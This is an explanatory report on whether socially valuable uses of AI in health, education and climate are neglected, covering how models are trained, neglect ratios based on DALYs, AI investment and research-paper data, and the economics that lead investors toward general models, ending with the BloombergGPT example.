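# Neglected applications of AI in health, education and climate

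## General and specialised AI, and what makes a use neglected

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that normally takes human intelligence, and products sold under that name vary widely in how much they can do. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, answers questions about tax law, drafts letters, corrects computer code and explains blood test results. Tuberculosis-reading software only flags signs of the disease in digital chest X-rays. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software for screening since 2021. It approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a WHO statement republished by the European AIDS Treatment Group (EATG). In its tuberculosis guideline, WHO (2025) also conditionally advises that the software may replace a human reader for people aged 15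 and over.

Investors have put far more money into the models behind chatbots than into tools like the tuberculosis reader. Some critics conclude that the industry neglects the problems where it could do the most good. They may be right, but they confuse how general a tool is with whether a problem gets the effort it deserves. A specialised tool can be well funded, and a problem can stay neglected while general models keep improving.

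### How a model learns, and how people test it

Both products use a model, which is a program that turns an input (a question, an X-ray) into an output (an answer, a warning). In nearly all current AI, the model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers build the network, but an automatic procedure sets the strengths from examples, so programmers do not write the rules for turning inputs into outputs. The strengths are numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

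Training is the process of setting a model's parameters. To train a model to detect tuberculosis, developers collect X-rays for which they already know the right answer. The untrained network's outputs are close to random. After each batch of images, the training procedure measures the errors and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them smaller. It repeats this many times, and the developers then check the result on images that weren't used in training. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) likens training to college and later use to working after graduation. The comparison gets the order of events right, but a graduate keeps learning at work, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developers train it again.

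A chatbot's model is made by the same procedure on a vastly larger scale. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples from across the internet and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters. The tuberculosis reader also has to be part of a larger system, which includes an X-ray machine.

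Developers can make a specialised medical model by training a finished general model further on medical data, a process called fine-tuning. Google did this with MedGemma, which it built from Gemma 3, a general model that comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The engineers first retrained the part that handles images, using more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) explains that they gave this medical material a weight of 2% in the training mixture and kept the original general data for the rest, so that the model would keep its existing abilities. In the next stage, which matched the language part to the new image part, medical images had a weight of 10%.

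Developers check whether such work has paid off with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers, the same for every model so that scores are comparable. Google's team ran MedGemma on 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, on 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams, and on several general tests to check that it had kept its wider abilities. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from AfriMed-QA, a pan-African collection. A single answer moves that score by four percentage points, which is too coarse to tell a good model from a fair one. Bengio and colleagues stress a further weakness of benchmarks, that good scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice because real work is messier than a test.

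### Breadth and size are separate

An AI model's size doesn't determine the range of jobs it can do, though people tend to think of small models as specialised and large ones as general.

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. To give officials something they could measure, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, a quantity that grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. A model with about a billion parameters and a substantial dataset would typically reach it. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model above the threshold that only forecasts weather or only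 transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose. A weather model may therefore take enormous computing power to train and still be narrow. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is small by current standards but general, since it handles text and images on any subject.

Four types of model cover most of the ground.

| Type | Breadth | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | One job | Often small | A tuberculosis reader |
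| Domain-specific | Several tasks in one field, learned from that field's data | Small or large | A weather or protein model |
| Domain-adapted | Strongest in one field, with general abilities underneath | That of the general model it started from | MedGemma |
| General-purpose | Many unrelated tasks | From a few billion parameters or fewer up to the largest in existence | Gemma 3, the models inside ChatGPT |

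The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of models for predicting the shapes of proteins. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) uses it as its example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, on the grounds that biologists can adapt such models to many tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing new molecules. Both descriptions are fair. The model does many things, but only within molecular biology, so it is domain-specific in the table's terms. The label affects budget totals, because an analyst who counts AlphaFold as general-purpose AI will find less money going to specialised science than an analyst who doesn't.

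General and specialised AI do not always compete for the same money. MedGemma, a medical model built from Google's Gemma 3, improved on Gemma 3 by 15.5% to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-ray collections not used in its development. It remained a general model that can discuss other subjects. The money Google spent on Gemma 3 therefore also paid for most of a medical tool.

### What "neglected" can mean

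Vanderelst and Speybroeck (2010), in *Quantifying the Lack of Scientific Interest in Neglected Tropical Diseases*, trace the label "neglected" to infections of the very poor, for which companies saw no profit in developing new drugs and official statistics probably understated the toll. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, in at least three senses: a use may get little money in absolute terms, little attention from researchers, or little of either relative to need.

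Low funding is the easiest sign of neglect to observe but the least informative, because a small budget may be right for a small problem. Leprosy receives less than 0.01% of the world's medical research budget. But it also causes very little of the world's ill health today, and research spending per year of healthy life lost to leprosy is about 18 times the average for all diseases. Dengue also receives more than its share of research money relative to the ill health it causes.

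Research attention shows up in papers, clinical trials and benchmarks, and for AI it is unevenly spread. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses 8,532 registered studies of AI in healthcare. Western Europe, North America and East Asia account for 81% of them, Africa for 2.2% and South Asia for 1.0%. These shares look bad because readers implicitly compare them with something else, such as how many people live in each region or how ill they are. India alone has more than 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of humanity. It is better to state such comparisons explicitly.

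The neglect ratio does that:

neglect ratio = share of AI money or research ÷ share of need

A ratio of one means that a problem's share of effort equals its share of the world's need, and a ratio below one means relative neglect. If need is measured by population, South Asia's ratio for AI trials is at most 0.06.

The standard measure of need in health is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* calculates a disease's total by adding the years of life lost to early death to the years of healthy life lost to disability. A person who dies 30 years early adds 30 DALYs, and one who lives for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of full health adds two. Unlike a count of deaths, DALYs put fatal and disabling diseases on the same scale.

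In *Poverty-related and neglected diseases*, von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues (2015) calculated a "neglect factor", the inverse of the neglect ratio, for 26 diseases of poverty. Together these diseases caused 13.8% of the world's DALYs and received 1.34% of spending on health research, for a neglect ratio of about 0.10. Dividing research spending per DALY for these diseases ($10.30) by the figure for all diseases ($107) gives the same ratio. Tuberculosis, at $12 per DALY, had a ratio of about 0.11. The combined figure hides a more than thousandfold spread, from roughly 0.002 for rheumatic fever, the most neglected, to 2.5 for dengue.

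The ratio can also be applied to AI research. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted the questions in health-AI benchmarks by what the user wanted and compared the shares with a national survey of visits to doctors' offices. Chronic disease management made up 5.5% of the questions, while chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits, a ratio of 0.14. Preventive care made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits, a ratio of 0.12. The shares for new, acute symptoms were almost identical, at 24.2% and 24%. Visits are a weaker measure than DALYs because they miss everyone who never gets to a doctor, but this weakness is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

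### Why need is the right comparison, and where it misleads

Of the three senses, the relative one is worth testing because the result could go either way. A test of absolute money would find neglect nearly everywhere, since almost any use of AI has little funding compared with a leading chatbot. It can also miss a shortfall in a large field. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) compared each disease group's share of 8.6 million papers with its share of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Heart and circulatory disease, though widely studied, had less research than its burden would suggest, as did the disorders of mothers and newborns. Cancer had more, and diabetes and kidney disease had about as much as their burden would suggest.

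Some ratios below one are unavoidable, though, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. The average ratio, weighted by need, is therefore always one, so if one problem's ratio is above one, another's must be below it. A ratio of 0.8 means little, but one that stays at 0.1 for years calls for an explanation.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to research. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the overall mismatch between papers and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. The fall was almost the same when they kept the distribution of research at its 1999 pattern and let only the burden change. Infectious disease had declined, while scientists had barely shifted their effort. A rising neglect ratio for a use of AI could likewise mean that the problem it addresses shrank.

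Von Philipsborn and colleagues have good reason to call the ratio's denominator, DALYs, "a very crude measure" of research needs. The right amount of research also depends on whether adequate treatments already exist, on the scientific chances of finding better ones, and on whether a weak health system could deliver them. The same applies to AI. A disease may do great harm in places where clean water would help more than any software. A disease can also look well served when its poorest patients are not. For example, a diabetes model designed for American hospitals counts towards diabetes everywhere, including in clinics that could never run it. If DALYs are undercounted, as Vanderelst and Speybroeck worry, a neglected disease will look less neglected than it is. Education and climate have no agreed equivalent of the DALY, so any ratio for them will rest on a more debatable choice, such as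 the number of children who cannot read or of people living on flood plains.

The ratio is still useful as a first screen, but it leaves three questions open. Are socially valuable uses of AI neglected relative to need? If so, what causes the neglect? Would better general-purpose models remove it without anyone building specialised tools?

Cuéllar and colleagues observe that commercial interest tends to be the main guide for widely used technologies in market economies. This is a plausible cause of neglect, but researchers' habits or a lack of data could produce the same low ratio and would call for different remedies. Kerry and Mishra report that generative tools, which include chatbots, are rapidly taking over functions that specialised systems used to handle, such as medical imaging. They also note that most medical-imaging systems still use specialised models, and they warn that an agenda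 centred on language models can crowd out investment in other kinds of AI. If a chatbot comes to read chest X-rays as well as a dedicated program does, at a price that a rural clinic can pay, low spending on dedicated programs will matter much less than it seems to now.

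## How money and research effort are divided among uses of AI

Testing whether a use of AI is neglected relative to need requires knowing how AI money is divided among uses. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, breaks down private investment using company data from the analytics firm Quid. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, 127.5% more than in 2024. Of that, $309.0 billion falls into 25 focus areas. The table shows the areas closest to health, education and climate, with the two largest areas for comparison.

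| Focus area | Investment in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of the 25 areas | Share without the largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | 143.22 | 46.3% | – |
| Data management and processing | 31.58 | 10.2% | 19.1% |
| Medicine and healthcare | 11.75 | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 10.58 | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Biotechnology | 4.84 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Energy management | 4.64 | 1.5% | 2.8% |
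| Educational technology | 1.44 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Educational technology ranked second to last in AI investment, just ahead of drones. AI tools for lawyers attracted more than two and a half times as much money as educational technology. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in one round, more than all educational AI companies worldwide raised that year.

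Health received much more money, with medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology together drawing $27.2 billion. That was about 9% of the listed total and more than robotics, defence and self-driving vehicles combined.

### Flaws in the categories

The largest category combines data centres, general-purpose models, research and governance. Stanford HAI advises treating it as a sign of growing investment in the foundations of AI, not as a measure of any one of them. The category also includes some spending that supports health and education. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 presumably counts under models, although students use ChatGPT for homework and patients ask it about their symptoms. Total investment in AI used in classrooms is therefore higher than $1.44 billion, but investment data can't show by how much. As a crude correction, the last column of the table excludes the largest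 category. Every other share then nearly doubles, but education still gets less than 1%.

These figures have no category for climate. The closest is energy management, which would include software that cuts a factory's power bill but not flood forecasting. A company that tells farmers when to sow might be counted under data management, under drones or not at all. The figures are therefore not enough to calculate a neglect ratio for climate, and the $4.64 billion for energy management is a poor substitute.

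Another $35.7 billion of the $344.7 billion falls outside the 25 areas, more than the three health categories received combined. Some of it may have gone to education, but education would have to have received about 44% of it to reach 5% of the total, which is hard to believe.

The data are also limited to private financing of companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, so they leave out government programmes, charitable grants and what large companies spend in their own laboratories. They would not include Google's work on MedGemma, the medical model built from Gemma 3, or the estimated $184 billion that Chinese state-backed funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. These gaps probably matter more for schools and weather services, which governments mostly pay for, than for advertising.

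The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* provides a partial check on Stanford HAI's figures. It uses data from another firm, Preqin, and covers only venture capital, the money investors put into young private companies in exchange for a stake. It puts the 2025 total for AI at $258.7 billion, of which $109.3 billion, or 42%, went to computing infrastructure and hosting. That share is close to the 46% in Stanford HAI's largest category, although the two categories are defined differently.

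The two sources differ much more on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The OECD total for 2025 is $35.3 billion, while Stanford HAI's is $170.9 billion, nearly five times as much. Part of the gap comes from the narrower scope of venture capital, but most of it must come from different decisions about which companies count as generative. Analysts could also disagree about which companies count as "educational technology". Even if the education figure were five times too low, the corrected share would be only a little over 2%.

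### Neglect ratios for education and health

A sector's share of world output is a simple measure of its importance to the economy. Health accounts for about a tenth of world output and education about a twentieth. Dividing the investment shares by these figures gives a neglect ratio of about 0.9 for health and 0.1 for education. Excluding the infrastructure and models category raises the ratios to about 1.6 and 0.2. By this measure, education looks neglected and health as a whole doesn't. Education would still look neglected if its output had been greatly overestimated, because its ratio would reach one only if it made up just half a percent of the world economy.

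Output is a poor guide to need, however, because it measures what people already pay for. An expensive American hospital adds a great deal to it, while a district without a clinic adds almost nothing. Health may score well partly because rich patients and their insurers pay a lot for care.

Measuring need in DALYs avoids this problem. DALYs count only health losses, so they can show whether AI money within health goes where people lose the most healthy life, but not whether health gets enough compared with education. The investment figures above aren't broken down by disease, so the best available answer is hypothetical. If the $27.2 billion for health AI followed the same pattern as the health research spending that von Philipsborn and colleagues studied, their 26 diseases of poverty would get about $360 million, compared with $3.7 billion if the money were divided in proportion to disease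 burden. The actual split could be better or worse, but a sector with an adequate overall ratio could easily contain diseases with a ratio of 0.1.

The division is most lopsided between countries. American companies received $285.9 billion of the world's private AI investment in 2025, or 83%, and companies in California alone received $218 billion. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share of investment is about 20 times its share of population. For India, whose companies received $4.1 billion, that ratio is about 0.07. No African country was in the top 15, and Sweden, in 15th place, received just under $1 billion.

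These ratios cover AI of every kind, and they show where the companies are, not where people use their products. Where developers are based still has some effect on which problems they notice and whose data they can get. Health research has a similar geography. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that North America, Europe and Oceania produce a larger share of the world's health papers than their share of the disease burden, while Asia, Africa and Latin America produce a smaller one. The diseases that most affect those first three regions also tend to receive more research than their burden would suggest.

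### Concentration in 2026

AI companies have raised far more money since the end of 2025, and much of it has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups of all kinds raised a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, or 43% of the start-up total. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, puts a single OpenAI round at $120 billion, more than 80 times what all educational AI companies raised in 2025.

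Venture funding was less concentrated in the third quarter. AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion total, or 64%, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That share was down from more than 70% in the second quarter but up 14 percentage points from a year earlier. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they took only about a third of all funding, compared with the 53% taken by 16 such companies in the second quarter. The accounting firm KPMG put total start-up funding for the third quarter somewhat higher, as Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reported.

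The 43% figure therefore depends heavily on when two companies happen to raise money. The same was true on a smaller scale in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic alone accounted for 29% of AI venture funding, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). The figure may also stop being informative, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as James reports. Money they raise on the stock market will not count as venture capital, so venture funding will look less concentrated even if the two companies keep raising as much as before.

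It is harder to say whether this boom has taken money away from other uses. James describes funding for AI start-ups outside general-purpose models as stable, with investors cautious because the leading companies keep releasing competing products. This suggests that specialised tools are receiving a smaller share of the total but no less money. If funding for one use of AI stays the same from one year to the next while the total doubles, its neglect ratio halves. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence of crowding out, in which specialised tools lose money, people or chips that they would otherwise have had.

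Some of the new money has also gone to health. In its list of billion-dollar rounds in the second quarter, Crunchbase groups Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, with the Chinese chatbot developer DeepSeek under "frontier labs". An analyst who relied on that label would count Isomorphic's round as funding for general AI rather than health.

### Language models and the rest of AI research

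Investment figures miss most of what universities do, so this section also looks at research papers. Concern that AI research was becoming too narrow predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) used software to sort AI papers from a large preprint server by theme and measured how evenly they were spread. The papers had stopped becoming more evenly spread in the years before the study. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of themes than purely academic ones and received more citations. Company researchers also did less work on the social and ethical implications of AI and on applications in fields such as health.

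Klinger and colleagues worried about this because an early lead can reinforce itself. A method that works attracts researchers, chips and data, which improve it further, while alternatives are neglected however promising they are in the long run. They had in mind deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data. Education, unlike advertising, doesn't produce such data in abundance, so a field that depended on deep learning alone could leave schools without suitable tools. The concern about data is weaker now, because developers can adapt a general model that learned language from the internet and so need less data from schools than they would have in 2022. But the study's broader finding, that companies spread their research less widely than universities do, still matters because companies already had a large influence on the field.

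Language models make up a much larger share of AI research than they did in 2019. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to analyze the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. The number of papers about large language models rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024, when they made up more than 60% of papers at language processing conferences, around 20% at machine learning conferences and about 10% at computer vision conferences.

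In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Those 3,720 papers were 19% of the 19,800 papers that year, up from less than 4% in 2022.

The number of papers on topics other than language models nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025, though their share of the field's papers fell.

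Not every topic grew, though. Papers on machine translation at ACL, the main language-processing conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly level since 2022. The conference grew from 1,651 papers in 2022 to 4,547 in 2025, so translation's share fell by nearly two-thirds. This may not hurt people who need translations, because general language models also translate, and some of the research has probably continued under another name.

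Estimates of the shift, and of how much attention remains for other kinds of AI, also depend on how papers are counted. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the topic label "large language models" applies to 447 of ACL's papers in 2025, about 10%. Xia and colleagues put the share at language-processing conferences above 60% in 2024. A keyword count finds papers that name language models prominently, while a person or machine reading the abstracts also finds papers that merely use one.

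Neither count can show that language models pushed other work out. Khanbayov and Kurban write in one caption that language models "have displaced" older language tasks, but they also state that explaining the causes of growth is beyond their study. The same shares would appear if translation researchers had switched topics, if reviewers had begun to reject work on anything else, or if newcomers had written all the extra papers. Only the first two would be displacement. Telling the three explanations apart requires records of what researchers submitted and what they worked on before. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, likewise cautions that its figures on published topics cannot show that AI research displaced anything without data on submissions and acceptances.

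Standard wording can also make research look less diverse than it is. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of scientific papers before and after the arrival of language models, to see whether scientists are converging on fewer topics. Physics and mathematics hardly changed. Papers in health and the life sciences seemed to grow much more alike after 2022, which could have meant that scientists were crowding into whatever AI does well. But most of the apparent fall in diversity disappeared when 105 stock phrases were removed. Biomedical journals had been standardising the format of papers, which made papers on different subjects look similar.

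### AI research in the name of social good

Only a small part of AI research sets out to solve social problems. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) reviewed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on AI agents for social good. These agents are systems that pursue a goal through steps such as planning, coordinating or monitoring, for example to allocate supplies after a disaster. They classified each paper by the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The most common was Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, rather than the goals on health, education or climate action.

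It is hard to say whether that is too much or too little attention, because no measure of need for justice is comparable to the DALY. The review is more useful for judging how closely the research addresses actual problems. Of the 112 papers, 82 (73%) named no place where the system would operate. Papers on health or the physical environment named a location 37% to 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for those on institutions and social policy, a group that includes education, although laws, courts and school systems differ greatly from country to country. Only 28 papers reported real-world use or even a small test. The others were conceptual or stopped at simulation.

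Nemkova and colleagues classified the papers from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some systems whose definite setting was described only in the full text. Even so, a neglect ratio based on papers would count all 112 as effort on social problems. If three-quarters of the systems never reached a user, the ratio would understate how neglected those problems are.

### Health research, disease burden and American funding

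The most detailed evidence on whether research follows need covers health research in general, most of which does not involve AI. To compare papers with disease burden, Schmallenbach and colleagues used a language model to match the subject headings of the 8.6 million papers they studied with disease categories, then checked the matches against physicians' judgements and an existing medical coding system. Their measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is closely related to the neglect ratio. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each disease group's share of research and its share of burden. It is zero when every ratio is one and rises as the ratios move away from one.

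The mismatch between research and disease burden shrank after 1999 because infectious disease declined; what researchers studied changed little. Schmallenbach and colleagues tested whether research responds after a delay by comparing the disease burden with research up to ten years later, and found no sign that it does. Basic research adjusted no better or worse than clinical research, and papers that acknowledged funding did no better than papers that didn't. Late-stage drug trials with industry involvement matched the disease burden less well than other research did, and they improved more slowly.

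Research can shift quickly when funders want it to. In 2019 respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8% of the world's DALYs and received 3% of its disease research, a neglect ratio of about 0.4. With COVID-19, the category's share of DALYs rose to 13% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, and its share of research rose to between 12% and 14%, which raised the ratio to around 0.9. This weakens the argument that scientists are too specialised to change subject, although a pandemic that shut down the richest countries is not a typical case.

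Schmallenbach and colleagues project that if research and disease burden both continue on their past trends, the divergence between them will rise from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050, because the decline of infectious disease can't keep closing the gap at the old rate. They also simulated the United States ending its funding for research led from other countries, by removing papers that acknowledged American public money and had a first author based abroad. A withdrawal over five years would leave the divergence at 0.25, which is 25% higher than the 0.20 expected on the trend. Over twenty years, it would undo almost half of the improvement of the previous two decades.

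A loss of American public research funding would hurt sub-Saharan Africa the most. That funding supported about 20% of papers led from the region, and 41% of those on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. The loss would also affect developers of health AI, because they can train a model for a disease only on data that someone has collected.

The simulation probably overstates the damage from a withdrawal, because it assumes that no paper with American support would have existed without it. Many of those projects had other funders, and new funders could replace the American money. China already accounts for 20% of the non-American funding for research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, and Britain accounts for 16% of the non-American funding for research on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. These shares don't measure how much either country would spend on research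 led from Africa.

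## Why investors put more into general models

Before funding a product, a private investor compares its cost with what the maker can collect from customers, and doesn't count benefits that go to anyone else. This comparison explains much of the gap between general models and their infrastructure, which attract nearly half of AI investment, and educational technology, which attracts half a percent. It also helps explain why some specialised companies still raise large sums. A simple model with four quantities and invented numbers illustrates the reasoning.

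### Who builds what

Let W be the social value of a use of AI over its lifetime, counting everyone who benefits. The maker can collect only a share, a, of that value from paying customers, so its revenue is aW, the appropriable value. Building a specialised model costs f, which includes training data, researchers and computing. Making a model usable in one setting costs c, the adaptation cost, which covers local data, testing, official approval, integration with existing systems, staff training and support.

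A specialist has to cover both costs and therefore enters the market only if

aW > f + c

A developer of general-purpose models sells the same model in many other markets, which have already paid for it. For one additional use, it needs only

aW > c

Generality removes f from the calculation but leaves c in place.

Suppose two products each have a social value of $500 million and an adaptation cost of $15 million, and a specialised model for either would cost $25 million. One is billing software for hospitals. It saves clerks' time and hospitals have budgets for it, so the maker collects 30% of the value. The other is a screening tool for a disease that mainly affects poor people. It would avert 100,000 DALYs, which society values at $5,000 each, but the patients and their clinics have very little money, so the maker collects only 2%.

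| $ million | Billing software | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Social value (W) | 500 | 500 |
| Maker's revenue (aW) | 150 | 10 |
| Specialist's profit, after f + c = 40 | 110 | –30 |
| General developer's profit, after c = 15 | 135 | –5 |
| Society's net gain if a specialist builds it | 460 | 460 |

Either company would build the billing software but not the screening tool, though society would gain just as much from the tool. The general developer would need only another $5 million to make the tool worth building, and a donor or a health ministry could provide that money.

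General models do help uses where the developer can collect between 3% and 8% of the social value. With these costs, a specialist needs at least 8%, while a general developer needs only 3%. A product with a share of 5% would bring in $25 million, enough to pay for adapting an existing model but not for building a new one. Such a product would exist only because revenue from other markets had paid for the general model.

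However, the condition for the general developer is too easily met, because it assumes that the company's staff have no more valuable work to do. According to *The finances of AI*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in annual revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million. Ten Anthropic employees bring in about $140 million a year on average, so a manager is unlikely to move them to a project that would make $10 million over its lifetime. An outside company could rent the general model and adapt it instead, but it would have to pay for usage on top of c. Many small markets are served this way.

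Investors also have to allow for failure. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), a defence of high profits by an American technology think tank, points out that successful products must pay for the ones that fail, and that regulators approve only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials. If the billing software had the same odds and the money had to be spent in advance, its expected revenue would fall from $150 million to about $21 million, which would still cover the general developer's $15 million cost but not the specialist's $40 million. Billing software surely fails less often than drugs do, but in general, the more a company must spend before it knows whether a product works, the more it loses if the product fails.

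The model also treats the maker's revenue as part of the social value, which isn't always true. Billing software may help a hospital claim more from insurers without making anyone healthier or saving any work. The hospital would pay for that, but most of its gain would be the insurers' loss. The maker could then earn more than the software adds to society.

### How much innovators keep

The 2% share in the screening tool example is close to the average for innovations of all kinds. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the total social surplus from innovation, according to NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

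The estimate combines two figures. In the first year, an innovator keeps about 7% of the benefit. That profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire, competitors copy the product and better ones appear, while the benefit to society continues. At a discount rate of about 9%, the two figures give the overall share:

7% × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

An innovator who keeps 2.2% of an innovation's social value breaks even only if that value is at least 45 times the cost. Many innovations are evidently worth that much, so a low share doesn't by itself rule out investment in a product. Investment depends on how the share compares with those of other products competing for the same money, and on how large the product's social value is relative to its costs.

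The share of an innovation's value that its developer can capture varies widely between industries. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and innovators can't keep its value for themselves, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents on well-defined products may let companies capture a large fraction. An AI model for developing drugs would therefore attract investors more easily than one for forecasting floods, even if the two were equally valuable and equally hard to build.

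Nordhaus's average describes American businesses between 1948 and 2001, so it covers only innovations that someone thought worth bringing to market. It leaves out products whose makers would have kept too little to cover their costs. The typical share for neglected uses of AI could well be lower than 2.2%.

People who disagree about policy can start from this number. ITIF cites it to argue that consumers gain the most from innovation and that high prices are a legitimate way to recover its costs. The argument is sound for innovation as a whole, since companies that keep only 2% of the benefit tend to innovate too little, but it doesn't show which innovations they will choose. Raising every share by half would take the billing software from 30% to 45% and the screening tool from 2% to 3%, and at 3% a general developer would only break even on the tool.

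### The risk of being overtaken

A product with enough paying customers can still fail if it loses them too soon. Suppose a specialised tool costs $20 million in total and earns $8 million a year, so it needs two and a half years to recover its cost. If general models match it after 18 months and its customers switch, it will have earned $12 million, which is $8 million less than it cost. An investor who expects this will not fund the tool, even though it would have earned $40 million over five years without that competition.

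An investor can decide against the tool without being certain that a general model will overtake it. If q is the probability of that happening at 18 months, expected revenue over five years is (40 – 28q) million dollars, which falls below $20 million once q exceeds about 71%. At a lower probability the tool is still worth funding, so a vague fear of general models isn't enough reason to reject it.

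For society, however, 18 months of use can be worth the cost. If the maker keeps 10% of the tool's value, annual revenue of $8 million means an annual benefit of $80 million, or $120 million over 18 months. Society would therefore gain from spending the $20 million even if the tool were certain to become obsolete soon. The benefit would be less than the cost only if the maker kept more than 60% of the value, far above Nordhaus's average.

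Recent price trends make it plausible that general models will quickly overtake specialised ones. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

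Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be due to this subsidy. If so, prices could fall more slowly once investors want their money back.

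These figures measure how quickly an ability gets cheaper after some AI system has it. They don't show how long general models take to match a specialised tool, which is what the investor needs to know. Once a general model matches the tool, though, a small dedicated program won't keep its price advantage for long. If reading an X-ray with a general model cost a dollar at that point, a 13-fold annual decline would take the price below 8 cents in a year and below 1 cent in two.

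Cheaper AI also helps specialists, because they can build on general models that others have released. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A company that starts from one of these has a much smaller f. If f fell to zero, the specialist's condition would be the same as the general developer's, and both would depend on c. Even then, the screening tool would not be built, because its $10 million in revenue wouldn't cover the $15 million needed for testing, approval and support.

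### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had about as good a case for a specialised language model as any organisation could have. Its analysts had collected and curated financial documents for forty years. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned this archive into 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text and added 345 billion tokens of general text. The team had a budget of 1.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and the final training run for the 50-billion-parameter model used 512 chips for about 53 days. The team argued that existing specialised models had already shown that general models could not replace them, and reported that BloombergGPT beat models of similar size on financial tasks by wide margins.

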